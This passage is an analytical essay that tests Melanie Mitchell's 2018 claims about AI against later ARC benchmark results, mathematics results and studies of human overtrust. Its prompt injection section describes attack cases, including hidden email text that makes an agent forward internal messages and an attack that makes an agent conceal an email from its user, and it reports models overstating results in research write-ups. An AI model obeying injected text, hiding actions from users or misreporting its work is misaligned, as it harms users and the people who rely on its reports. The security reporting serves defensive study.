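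That improvement doesn't refute Mitchell by itself. In the abstract of the reprint, she claims only that deeper networks and larger datasets *alone* are unlikely to be enough, and companies have changed their training methods as well as using larger models and datasets. So we need to know what caused the improvement, and whether the models have gained the flexibility she meant by understanding or only better scores.

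### The op-ed's own examples

Two of her examples were single sentences, about the "bear headed" man and the pig in a writing pen. Nobody seems to have retested them systematically. A correct answer would now prove little, because the op-ed has been on the web for eight years and its examples may well be in the training data. A fair retest would need new sentences that depend on the same kind of knowledge.

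On Quanta Magazine's podcast in August 2026, the mathematician Steven Strogatz recalled Mitchell's example of a program that played an Atari game brilliantly until someone moved the paddle. He asked her whether it was still true that machines couldn't transfer their skill. Mitchell answered that the program had learned only that game, whereas developers train large language models on everything, so "in some sense, they don't have to transfer anything". She added that we don't know what the training data contain.

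This is a reasonable answer, but it makes her original claim much harder to test, because whenever a model solves a problem, a sceptic can suppose that its training data included something similar. The best solution is to test models on unpublished problems.

### The ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 with this in mind. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to cut out whatever lies inside the largest rectangle. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles secret. The puzzles test something very close to what Mitchell said was missing, the ability to form an abstract concept from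 a few examples and apply it to a new case.

In the 2024 ARC contest, the best program solved about 54 per cent of the private puzzles. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5 per cent of a different set of 100 puzzles. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that the computing cost close to $5,000 per puzzle. People had averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier public set.

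Chollet and his colleagues then released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning contest entry solved 24.03 per cent of it in 2025 and 91.25 per cent in December 2026.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it must experiment to learn what each control does and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes this as a change from measuring "passive" intelligence to how well a system adapts on the fly. It is a harder test than moving the paddle in Breakout, because the whole game is new.

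Leading models scored under 1 per cent when the games came out. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figures for two newer models, 70.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

All these scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that controls a model's input, memory and access to tools. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 100 per cent. Constantin (2026) concludes, in the words of her title, that *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

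That conclusion is too strong. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described what such a change can involve. One setting let an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keep its reasoning from move to move. The other condensed old material when there was too much to hold. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but with these settings GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly, and giving her a notebook would only let her show what she could already do. But a company that runs the model differently can't count on the higher score.

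How Astra plays matters as much as its score. ARC Prize reports that in one game it kept compact notes on the level it had reached, the position of a rotating part, the lengths of the mechanisms and what each control did. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, quotes this with approval in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the system impressive but says the key question is how robust this ability is, which nobody yet knows.

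Mitchell had set much the same requirement in March, when she told Benjamin Riley in an interview that dealing with novelty takes something like a world model, or a collection of them, together with analogy (Riley, 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). She didn't think large language models had that capacity yet. Six months later, Astra was making usable models of games it had never seen, so she was right to include the "yet". But the games are tiny worlds with fixed rules, and the result doesn't show that Astra could do the same in a kitchen or on a road.

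### Right grids, unintended rules

Mitchell's own group has focused on whether models solve such puzzles in the intended way. She helped design ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles, with 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, gave these puzzles to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model to produce the grid and state its rule in words, then compared these rules with ones that people had written for an earlier study.

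Models normally receive the puzzle grids as arrays of numbers that serve only as labels for colours, such as 2 for red and 3 for green. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. A person wrote exactly that, and so, in effect, did Claude. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude took the second smallest of the numbers that occurred least often, which happened to be right.

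On the number arrays, o3 solved 77 per cent of the puzzles at its best setting, slightly more than the 73 per cent people solved. But in the runs whose rules the team compared, about 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. In her talk, Mitchell rounded these results, saying that models stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time and people about 90 per cent.

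The human figure is uncertain. The team couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave with correct grids, mostly because the rules were unclear or missing. If all of these rules relied on shortcuts, the human figure would rise from 7 to 26 per cent, about the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the exact gap between people and o3 remains unknown.

People had also seen coloured pictures, so they had no number codes to exploit. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the arrays, but reply that others have used high scores on them to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions. Their reply is a good answer to that claim, but it doesn't show that the models can't form the intended abstractions.

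The models did far worse when the team gave them pictures, but their scores now understated their ability. With Python tools, o3 produced the right grid for 29.2 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. For Gemini the figures were 5.8 and 23.5 per cent. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, an error that has nothing to do with abstraction. The team had therefore found both successes that hid a lack of competence and failures that hid competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers readily raise the first possibility when they assess language models, but hardly ever the second.

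### Changing details that should not matter

In 2023 researchers reported that GPT-3 matched or nearly matched people on four tests of analogy, including the letter strings that Mitchell had worked on with Hofstadter. A model that has grasped a rule should be able to cope when an irrelevant detail changes, so Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested GPT models with invented alphabets. If l and x swap places and abc changes to abd, then ijk should change to ijx, because x now follows k. In other versions, symbols such as % and & replaced the letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 did substantially worse.

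Those models are old now, but the ConceptARC team tried a similar change on a much newer one. They gave GPT-5.2 the public test puzzles from the first two versions of ARC, with the digits replaced by symbols. For example, 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark. Over two runs, its scores on the first version fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67 per cent. On the second version, they fell from about 23 per cent in both runs to 17 and 13 per cent.

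The team suspects that training on ARC puzzles had fitted GPT-5.2 to the usual digits. Alternatively, rows of punctuation may be harder for a model to read, which would be a problem of perception. The experiment was preliminary and can't distinguish between these explanations. But the model kept more than four-fifths of its score on the first version, which it couldn't have done if it had relied entirely on the digits.

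In a June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell gives an example from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since the smaller ones still count. All the models tested did substantially worse on problems with such details.

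Jia and Liang had found the same weakness in reading programs, so it persisted from small specialised networks to large language models. But the Apple team first released its study in October 2024, and models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mitchell presents the result as evidence about today's systems, but the study needs to be repeated on those systems before it can support that claim.

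### Five uses for one rule

On the Quanta podcast, Strogatz asked Mitchell what would count as evidence that a machine understands. She said there are many kinds of understanding, and that "deep" understanding might just be understanding something along many dimensions. For example, a chatbot may write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways on questions about it.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, turned this idea into a test. The name joins ARC to the "potemkin understanding" of Mancoridis and colleagues. A person who has worked out the rule of an ARC puzzle can do more with it than fill in one grid, so the test asks a model to use each rule in five other ways:

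1. Write a program that carries out the rule.
2. Judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it.
3. Make up a new pair that follows it.
4. Repair a pair that breaks it.
5. Work backwards from a finished grid to a starting grid that could have produced it.

The team tested five models from 2026, mostly at low reasoning effort, on 400 public ARC puzzles and on 50 new ones that it had made itself. It ran everything twice. These are the percentages of puzzles on which each model succeeded:

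| Model | Public puzzles: usual test | Public puzzles: all five uses | New puzzles: usual test | New puzzles: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 1.0 |

The usual test is a poor guide to how models do on the five other uses. Gemini and Claude score almost the same on the usual test, but Gemini does far better on all five other uses. Kimi scores lowest on the usual test but about matches Claude on those five uses.

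The very low scores should be interpreted carefully, because passing all five tests is harder than passing one. Someone who passed each test nine times in ten, independently, would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Gemini did about as well on the public puzzles, at 58.2 per cent. There are also no human scores to compare. Beger and colleagues kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author solved it, usually within a guess or two, but they didn't give people the five tests. We therefore can't say how far below human performance 8 per cent is, though it would be surprising if people did so badly.

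On the public puzzles, models that could write a correct program failed to make up a valid new pair 16 per cent of the time and failed to work backwards 10 per cent of the time, as calculated from the study's published counts. These are real gaps, but much smaller than the 40 per cent failure rates that Mancoridis and colleagues found when older models had to use concepts they had just defined. The study also reports that when a model had written a correct program for a public puzzle but got another use wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21 per cent of the time. This sounds worse for the models than it is, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program.

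Some of the failures also come from inconsistency. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 of those puzzles were the same in both runs. The team retested it on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Trying five different uses once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent for trying a single use five times. So asking for different uses finds some extra failures, but repeating the same request would have exposed most of the failures anyway.

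The drop on new puzzles supports Mitchell better. On the usual test, GPT-5.4's score fell from 84 to 31 per cent. The team estimates that the new puzzles are probably harder, but developers have also trained at least some models, reportedly including Claude Opus 4.6, on the public ones, so familiarity must account for part of the high public scores. The models that did best on ARC-AGI-3 later in the year have not taken this test, and testing them is the obvious next step.

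### What produced the gains?

Mitchell acknowledges that much of AI's progress has come from larger models and more data. Asked on the podcast what had surprised her most, she said she "never would've dreamed" that the field could come so far "just by training these models on huge amounts of human-generated language and images".

However, the gains in reasoning are due in large part to a change of method. Developers make a reasoning model such as o3 by training a large language model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This works best in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. The finished model can spend longer on harder problems.

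The clearest evidence comes from comparisons that leave the network unchanged. When the PotARCin team switched off Claude Opus 4.6's extended thinking, its success on all five uses fell from 37.6 to 21.8 per cent. OpenAI's two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing the model's size. The winning programs in the ARC-AGI-2 contest can run offline. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to methods that adapt a program while it solves a puzzle.

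Mitchell was therefore right that scale alone would not be enough, at least for the best results so far. She was less right about what to do instead, since the field kept big networks and added reinforcement learning, which itself uses a great deal of computing, along with better memory and tools. Companies didn't get models to write out their working through the long study of cognition she had in mind, though the technique is arguably a lesson from human thought. On the podcast she acknowledged that the early attempt to program machines to think as people do had not succeeded the way learning from data has.

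### Mathematics and research

The view that the models only recombine what they have read is hardest to defend in mathematics, where three problems were solved in 2026 with proofs that no training data contained. AI solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, and in November the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject, was proved with AI.

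Mitchell spoke to Strogatz before the last of these results. She agreed that the solution of Erdős's problem was creative because it joined two areas of mathematics in a new way, but she doubted that success in mathematics would carry over to other fields. She compared it to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world chess champion, which led to little progress elsewhere. She also cited an old saying in AI that easy things are hard and hard things are easy.

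The comparison with chess is only half convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the models that prove theorems also write programs, translate and hold conversations. She makes a stronger point when she says that mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. Most work can't be checked this way, so a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis could still be a poor judge of what a frightened patient wants to know.

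"Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, tested models on a more open-ended problem. They had to invent a way of training AI as good as one that human researchers had recently found, and they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. Without having seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of its improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

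So the same model that proved the cycle double cover conjecture did poorly at a piece of research in its own field. This fits Mitchell's view that success in one area is weak evidence of success in another. It isn't evidence that the model lacks ordinary human understanding, though, because most people could not have invented the method either. The overstated write-ups are more worrying for anyone who has to rely on a model's account of its own work.

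### The two forecasts

These results make it possible to judge the forecasts that Mitchell was certain would fail. In lecture slides, Mitchell (2022) dates Shane Legg's forecast to 2008 and quotes more of what Mark Zuckerberg said in 2015. Zuckerberg called passing human level one of Facebook's *goals* for the next five to ten years, which is not quite a prediction.

Either way, it had not happened by the end of 2025, so Mitchell was right. The best model Beger and colleagues tested that year solved 29 per cent of the ConceptARC puzzles when shown them as pictures, while people solved 73 per cent. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Zuckerberg's company, scored much lower than the three reasoning models they tested.

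Legg predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. It has if human level means doing better than most people on most written tests, but not if it means being able to learn and do any job that a person can. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, has the subtitle "The evidence is clear". In September Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, described GPT-6 Astra as artificial general intelligence. Marcus disputed this and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

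Mitchell can still argue that Legg's forecast was wrong, but she can no longer be certain. He made it ten years before her op-ed, when deep learning had hardly begun, and serious people now think it has come true.

She still relies on the failures of earlier forecasters. In her Yale Review essay, she recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better within five years. There is now a shortage of radiologists. She also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do. She argues convincingly that forecasters look at tasks, such as reading a scan, but a job also requires someone to see how the tasks fit together and to adapt when circumstances change. The essay gives no example of a sceptic who was wrong,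 though her own op-ed would have supplied one.

### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell presents the current form of her argument in the Yale Review essay "Jagged Intelligence". The title is a recent term for being excellent at some problems and poor at others that people find similar. She writes that today's systems "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't".

She starts from how we judge one another. If a person can solve hard equations, we assume they can also do simple sums, and we're nearly always right, because one human skill often predicts others like it. This inference fails with AI, so a good score on a test may be a poor predictor of what a system will do in real use, and people can't tell where to trust it.

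Three further problems make the scores even less reliable. The test questions may be in the training data. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a system could handle a small variation in the questions. Finally, a system may be right for the wrong reason. On the podcast, Mitchell described one that could still answer questions about scientific diagrams after researchers took the diagrams away.

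She traces the jaggedness to the way developers train language models. People are curious, have bodies, act on the world and care about the consequences, while a language model learns by predicting text. This explanation is the weakest part of the essay. The same training also produced the successes, so it can't by itself explain why a model fails on one problem but not on a similar one. She also treats bodies as more important here than she did three months earlier, when she told Riley that she was "agnostic" about whether intelligence requires one.

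Mitchell concedes a good deal in the essay, though she doesn't present it as a concession. She no longer predicts that human-level AI will fail to arrive, and says it is unclear whether anyone can forecast the field accurately. She doesn't tell researchers to step back from big networks, and she accepts that AI can replace human intelligence in some domains. She says the systems' world models, "if any", are not like ours. In the op-ed she described the lack of humanlike understanding as a barrier to progress, but she now treats it mainly as a reason why progress is hard to measure and failures are hard to foresee.

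This version is easier to defend, since it could still be true if a model proved the Riemann hypothesis. It is also harder to refute, because any system will fail somewhere. To be more than a description, it needs a claim about whether the unevenness is shrinking, and the essay offers no measurements over time. Results on ARC could support either side. Models went from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent on the newest version of ARC in eight months, which suggests the gaps close quickly. But the models of early 2026 did much worse on the PotARCin team's new puzzles than on the public ones, which suggests some gaps close only where developers have trained their models.

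Mitchell hopes that mechanistic interpretability will settle such questions. She told Strogatz that it could show what kinds of mistakes these systems are likely to make, and perhaps how to fix them, but she didn't think anyone had yet worked out quite how to do it.

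## Can today's systems still be fooled on purpose?

In 2018 Mitchell called deliberate attacks "even more worrisome" than ordinary errors, thinking mainly of attackers who wanted a system to misread pictures or sounds. Attackers can still fool today's systems, but the main worry is now text. Many systems now read their users' email, browse the web, write code and spend money, so an attacker who fools one can make it take actions as well as mislabel its input.

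### What became of the stop sign and the hidden command

As far as the public record shows, nobody has caused a serious accident or a large theft with an altered road sign, an invisible change to a picture or a command hidden in music. Cars on the market have proved harder to fool than laboratory studies suggested. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee made two 2016 Teslas misread a speed limit sign, but the trick did not seem to work on a newer version of the same camera. In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues reported testing published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time on particular systems, but few carried over to others. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it.

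This is some evidence of progress, though nobody ran the same tests on a range of cars in 2018. For voice assistants, it's hard to find measurements that would allow a comparison.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats that text as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages. The user asks an AI agent to summarise the inbox, and if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as if the user had requested it.

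To explain why this is so hard to prevent, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared it in December 2025 with an older attack called SQL injection. In that attack, someone types a database command into a website's form, and a carelessly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the visitor's text to the database separately, as data, so the database never treats it as a command.

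A language model has no such separate channel. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts priority, but training only makes the model more likely to follow that priority, and nothing in the software enforces it.

In 2017, Jia and Liang fooled reading programs by adding irrelevant sentences to Wikipedia paragraphs, but this could only make the programs give wrong answers. A fooled agent can do more damage because it can also access private information and take actions. Anthropic, in describing how it defends browser agents, says that any web page, advertisement or embedded document might carry an attack, and that an agent fooled by one could click buttons, fill in forms or download files.

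### How often attacks succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, from the middle of 2025, describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 leading models to break their rules. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4 per cent of attempts. Attacks through outside material worked better than direct requests. For breaches of confidentiality, they succeeded 29.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.8 per cent for direct requests. On a selected set of attacks, most models broke nearly every kind of rule within ten tries.

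*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, harder contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several AI companies. Attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, also keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out.

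The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and fooled all of them. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and attacks on Gemini did so in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could read the agent's whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to cause, while real attackers usually have to guess.

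The contest also gives some support to Mitchell's use of the word "undetectable", since a user who sees only a sensible summary of her inbox has no reason to suspect anything.

Gray Swan has built a benchmark from attacks that succeeded in its contests. The benchmark estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 tries, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. On nearly the same set of attacks, Anthropic reports 6.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 4.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. Most models from other companies in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24 and 53 per cent.

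The improvement is even larger for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in this setting worked 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had got through by the 200th attempt. In Anthropic's September test, two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, in two of 14 scenarios. The attackers may not have been equally good in both tests, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

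### A score depends on the attacker

These figures show how a model did against particular attacks, and a better attacker can change them completely, as Anthropic's tests of coding agents show. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It then trained a stronger attacker for longer, on more varied attacks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded against each model with extended thinking on. "Checks" are programs that inspect material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

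| Model | First attacker | First attacker, with checks | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 2.05 | 56.87 | 12.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 | 2.42 | 86.87 | 34.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 | 0.39 | 90.93 | 18.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 19.47 | 15.76 |

Opus 5's resistance fell from about 97 per cent of attempts to 9 per cent when a stronger attacker was used and nothing else changed. Even with the checks, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios against every model. Anthropic describes this as a stress test because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios used to score it. A criminal would rarely have that advantage, and making 200 attempts might attract attention.

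The rows are also hard to compare, because when a request to one of Anthropic's newer models looks dangerous, a filter passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in Fable 5.1's row under the stronger attacker went through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the filter may have left Fable 5.1 the easier requests.

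New attacks can also raise a model's attack success rate on a benchmark. In July, The Decoder reported that Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0 per cent within 15 tries. By September, after an update added new scenarios and hundreds of new attacks, it was 4.8 per cent. Gray Swan has kept running contests for this reason. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August, as well as a public competition to attack agents as companies deploy them.

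Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker, because sending another email costs almost nothing. If an attack works one time in a thousand and someone sends it to a million inboxes that AI agents read, about a thousand agents will follow its instructions.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

In 2018 Mitchell could say only that hackers might do such things "in principle", but criminals are now trying. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. Another security company, Check Point, recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detected injections between March and May 2026, to nearly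 1 per cent of the prompts it observed, according to *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

Companies that sell protection have a commercial interest in such figures, and a detected attempt did not necessarily succeed. The reports show that attackers are interested, but not how much money or data anyone has lost. On present evidence, Mitchell was right about where the danger was heading, but the serious harm she feared remains poorly documented.

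### Can anyone fix it for good?

Neither OpenAI nor the NCSC expects a complete solution. In December 2025, just after releasing a browser with an agent in it, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025; reported in Fortune, 2025). The document also says that an agent becomes a more valuable target as it becomes more useful. The NCSC thought that prompt injection might never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

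Results since then have been better than those statements suggest. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and reports that resistance to injected instructions in its own tests rose from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 per cent for Astra. Anthropic adds two checks, one on what goes into the model and one on what the agent is about to do. In its browser tests, 2.64 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded without these checks, and none succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios with them.

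Finding no failures in 110 scenarios is good, but it can't show that the failure rate is zero. If the safeguards failed in 2.7 per cent of scenarios like these, a test of this size would still find no failures about one time in twenty. Outside researchers also keep finding ways to get past safeguards. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four teams had, within ten days, broken AI agents including Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

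The NCSC advises planning for some attacks to succeed. According to The Record, the agency prefers to think of a language model as a "confused deputy", a program that an unauthorized person tricks into misusing its authority. Companies then have to manage the remaining risk through design. For example, they can let an agent read strangers' emails but not send any, or require the user to approve each payment. Dziemian and colleagues likewise recommend restricting what agents can do and preventing untrusted text from controlling their actions. These restrictions make agents less useful. The Record reports that the person who proposed one such solution admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

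This supports Mitchell's practical advice not to give AI too much autonomy, whether or not she is right about the cause.

### How a model's gullibility differs from a person's

OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams is a fair challenge to Mitchell. People understand what they read, yet they pay false invoices and give their passwords to callers who claim to be from the bank. They also have no separate channel for instructions, since a secretary reads her employer's notes the same way she reads a stranger's letter.

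Knowing who the two people are usually protects her. If the letter contains an instruction to post the firm's correspondence to an unfamiliar address, she treats it as a fact about the letter, and probably a suspicious one, whereas she would treat the same words from her employer as an order. This is very close to Rota's point that meaning depends on the role something plays in a context, and prompt injection looks like a failure to recognise that role. The NCSC similarly says that a model doesn't understand text the way a person does. Understanding therefore gives people much of the protection that a strict boundary gives a database.

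A con artist also has to fool people one at a time, and people differ, whereas copies of a model are alike and even different models share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their collection that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models. Between 44 and 81 per cent worked on each one. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Some of those texts would probably confuse a human assistant more than persuade her.

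People also become wary, as a secretary would on receiving an eleventh strange letter, whereas each attempt on the models in these tests started fresh. During the competition, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts.

These differences suggest that models are fooled in unusual ways, but they don't show that people would do better overall. Unlike Jia and Liang's study, the evaluations of agents include no human comparison, and a tired employee with 200 emails to answer might be fooled too.

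If understanding protects against deception and grows with general ability, more capable models should be harder to fool, but the evidence for this is weak. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a test of graduate-level science and found a correlation of −0.31, which is in the expected direction but could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the opposite pattern in OpenAI's tests of the GPT-5.6 family, with attack success rates of 3.77 per cent for Sol, the most capable model, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna.

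Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. OpenAI likewise attributes Astra's progress to training against attacks. A science test is admittedly a poor measure of whether a model will follow the right person's instructions, so Mitchell could reply that the models have become more knowledgeable without the kind of understanding that matters here.

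Her view also predicts that a model trained to resist known attacks will remain vulnerable to new ones, and Opus 5's collapse against the stronger attacker fits that prediction. Astra's performance in another test is some evidence against it. OpenAI tested its models on a simulated message board filled with improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52 per cent of trials, while Astra read the board and followed none.

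## Do people trust AI systems more than they should?

Mitchell's op-ed warned that people will trust AI too much but gave no evidence for this claim. Psychologists had already been studying the problem for about twenty years, and researchers have since run similar experiments with language models.

People overtrust a system when they rely on it more, or give it more autonomy, than its reliability warrants. A single mistake doesn't show overtrust, because someone who relies on a system that is right 95 per cent of the time will sometimes accept a wrong answer. For each study, we have to ask whether the people in it would have done better by relying on the system less, or by choosing more carefully when to rely on it.

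### Weizenbaum's warning

In her March 2026 interview with Riley, Mitchell traced the worry about overtrust to Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. She recalled that he feared people would treat AI systems as human, trust them "more than they should be trusted" and hand them control.

ELIZA looked for keywords in what a user typed and turned them into a reply. A user who mentioned her mother might be asked to say more about her family. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, ELIZA's creator was shocked that people wanted to talk to the program in private, that therapists suggested automated therapy, and that some users believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding natural language.

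Weizenbaum saw that this mattered well beyond chatbots. In a passage quoted in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he observed that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output. He wrote that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and a machine that seems to understand also seems to have judgement worth believing.

Among people, fluency is a fairly good sign of knowledge. Someone who can talk clearly and at length about kidney disease has usually studied it. A language model writes equally well whether it is right or wrong, so its fluency is a much weaker sign, but we still respond to it as we would to a person's. In a 2025 conversation with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Mitchell said she suspects this response is deeply ingrained (Narayanan and Mitchell, *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*).

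People also trust a system that usually works, such as a self-driving car that goes wrong on only one trip in a hundred. As they check it less, they miss more of its errors, so it seems even more reliable than it is.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system without checking it against other available information. It can cause two kinds of error, which the psychologist Linda Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report for NASA. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't report it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the system, even if other evidence contradicts it.

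Skitka and her colleagues had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes failed but the instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

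Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with only 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the instruments would have shown the error.

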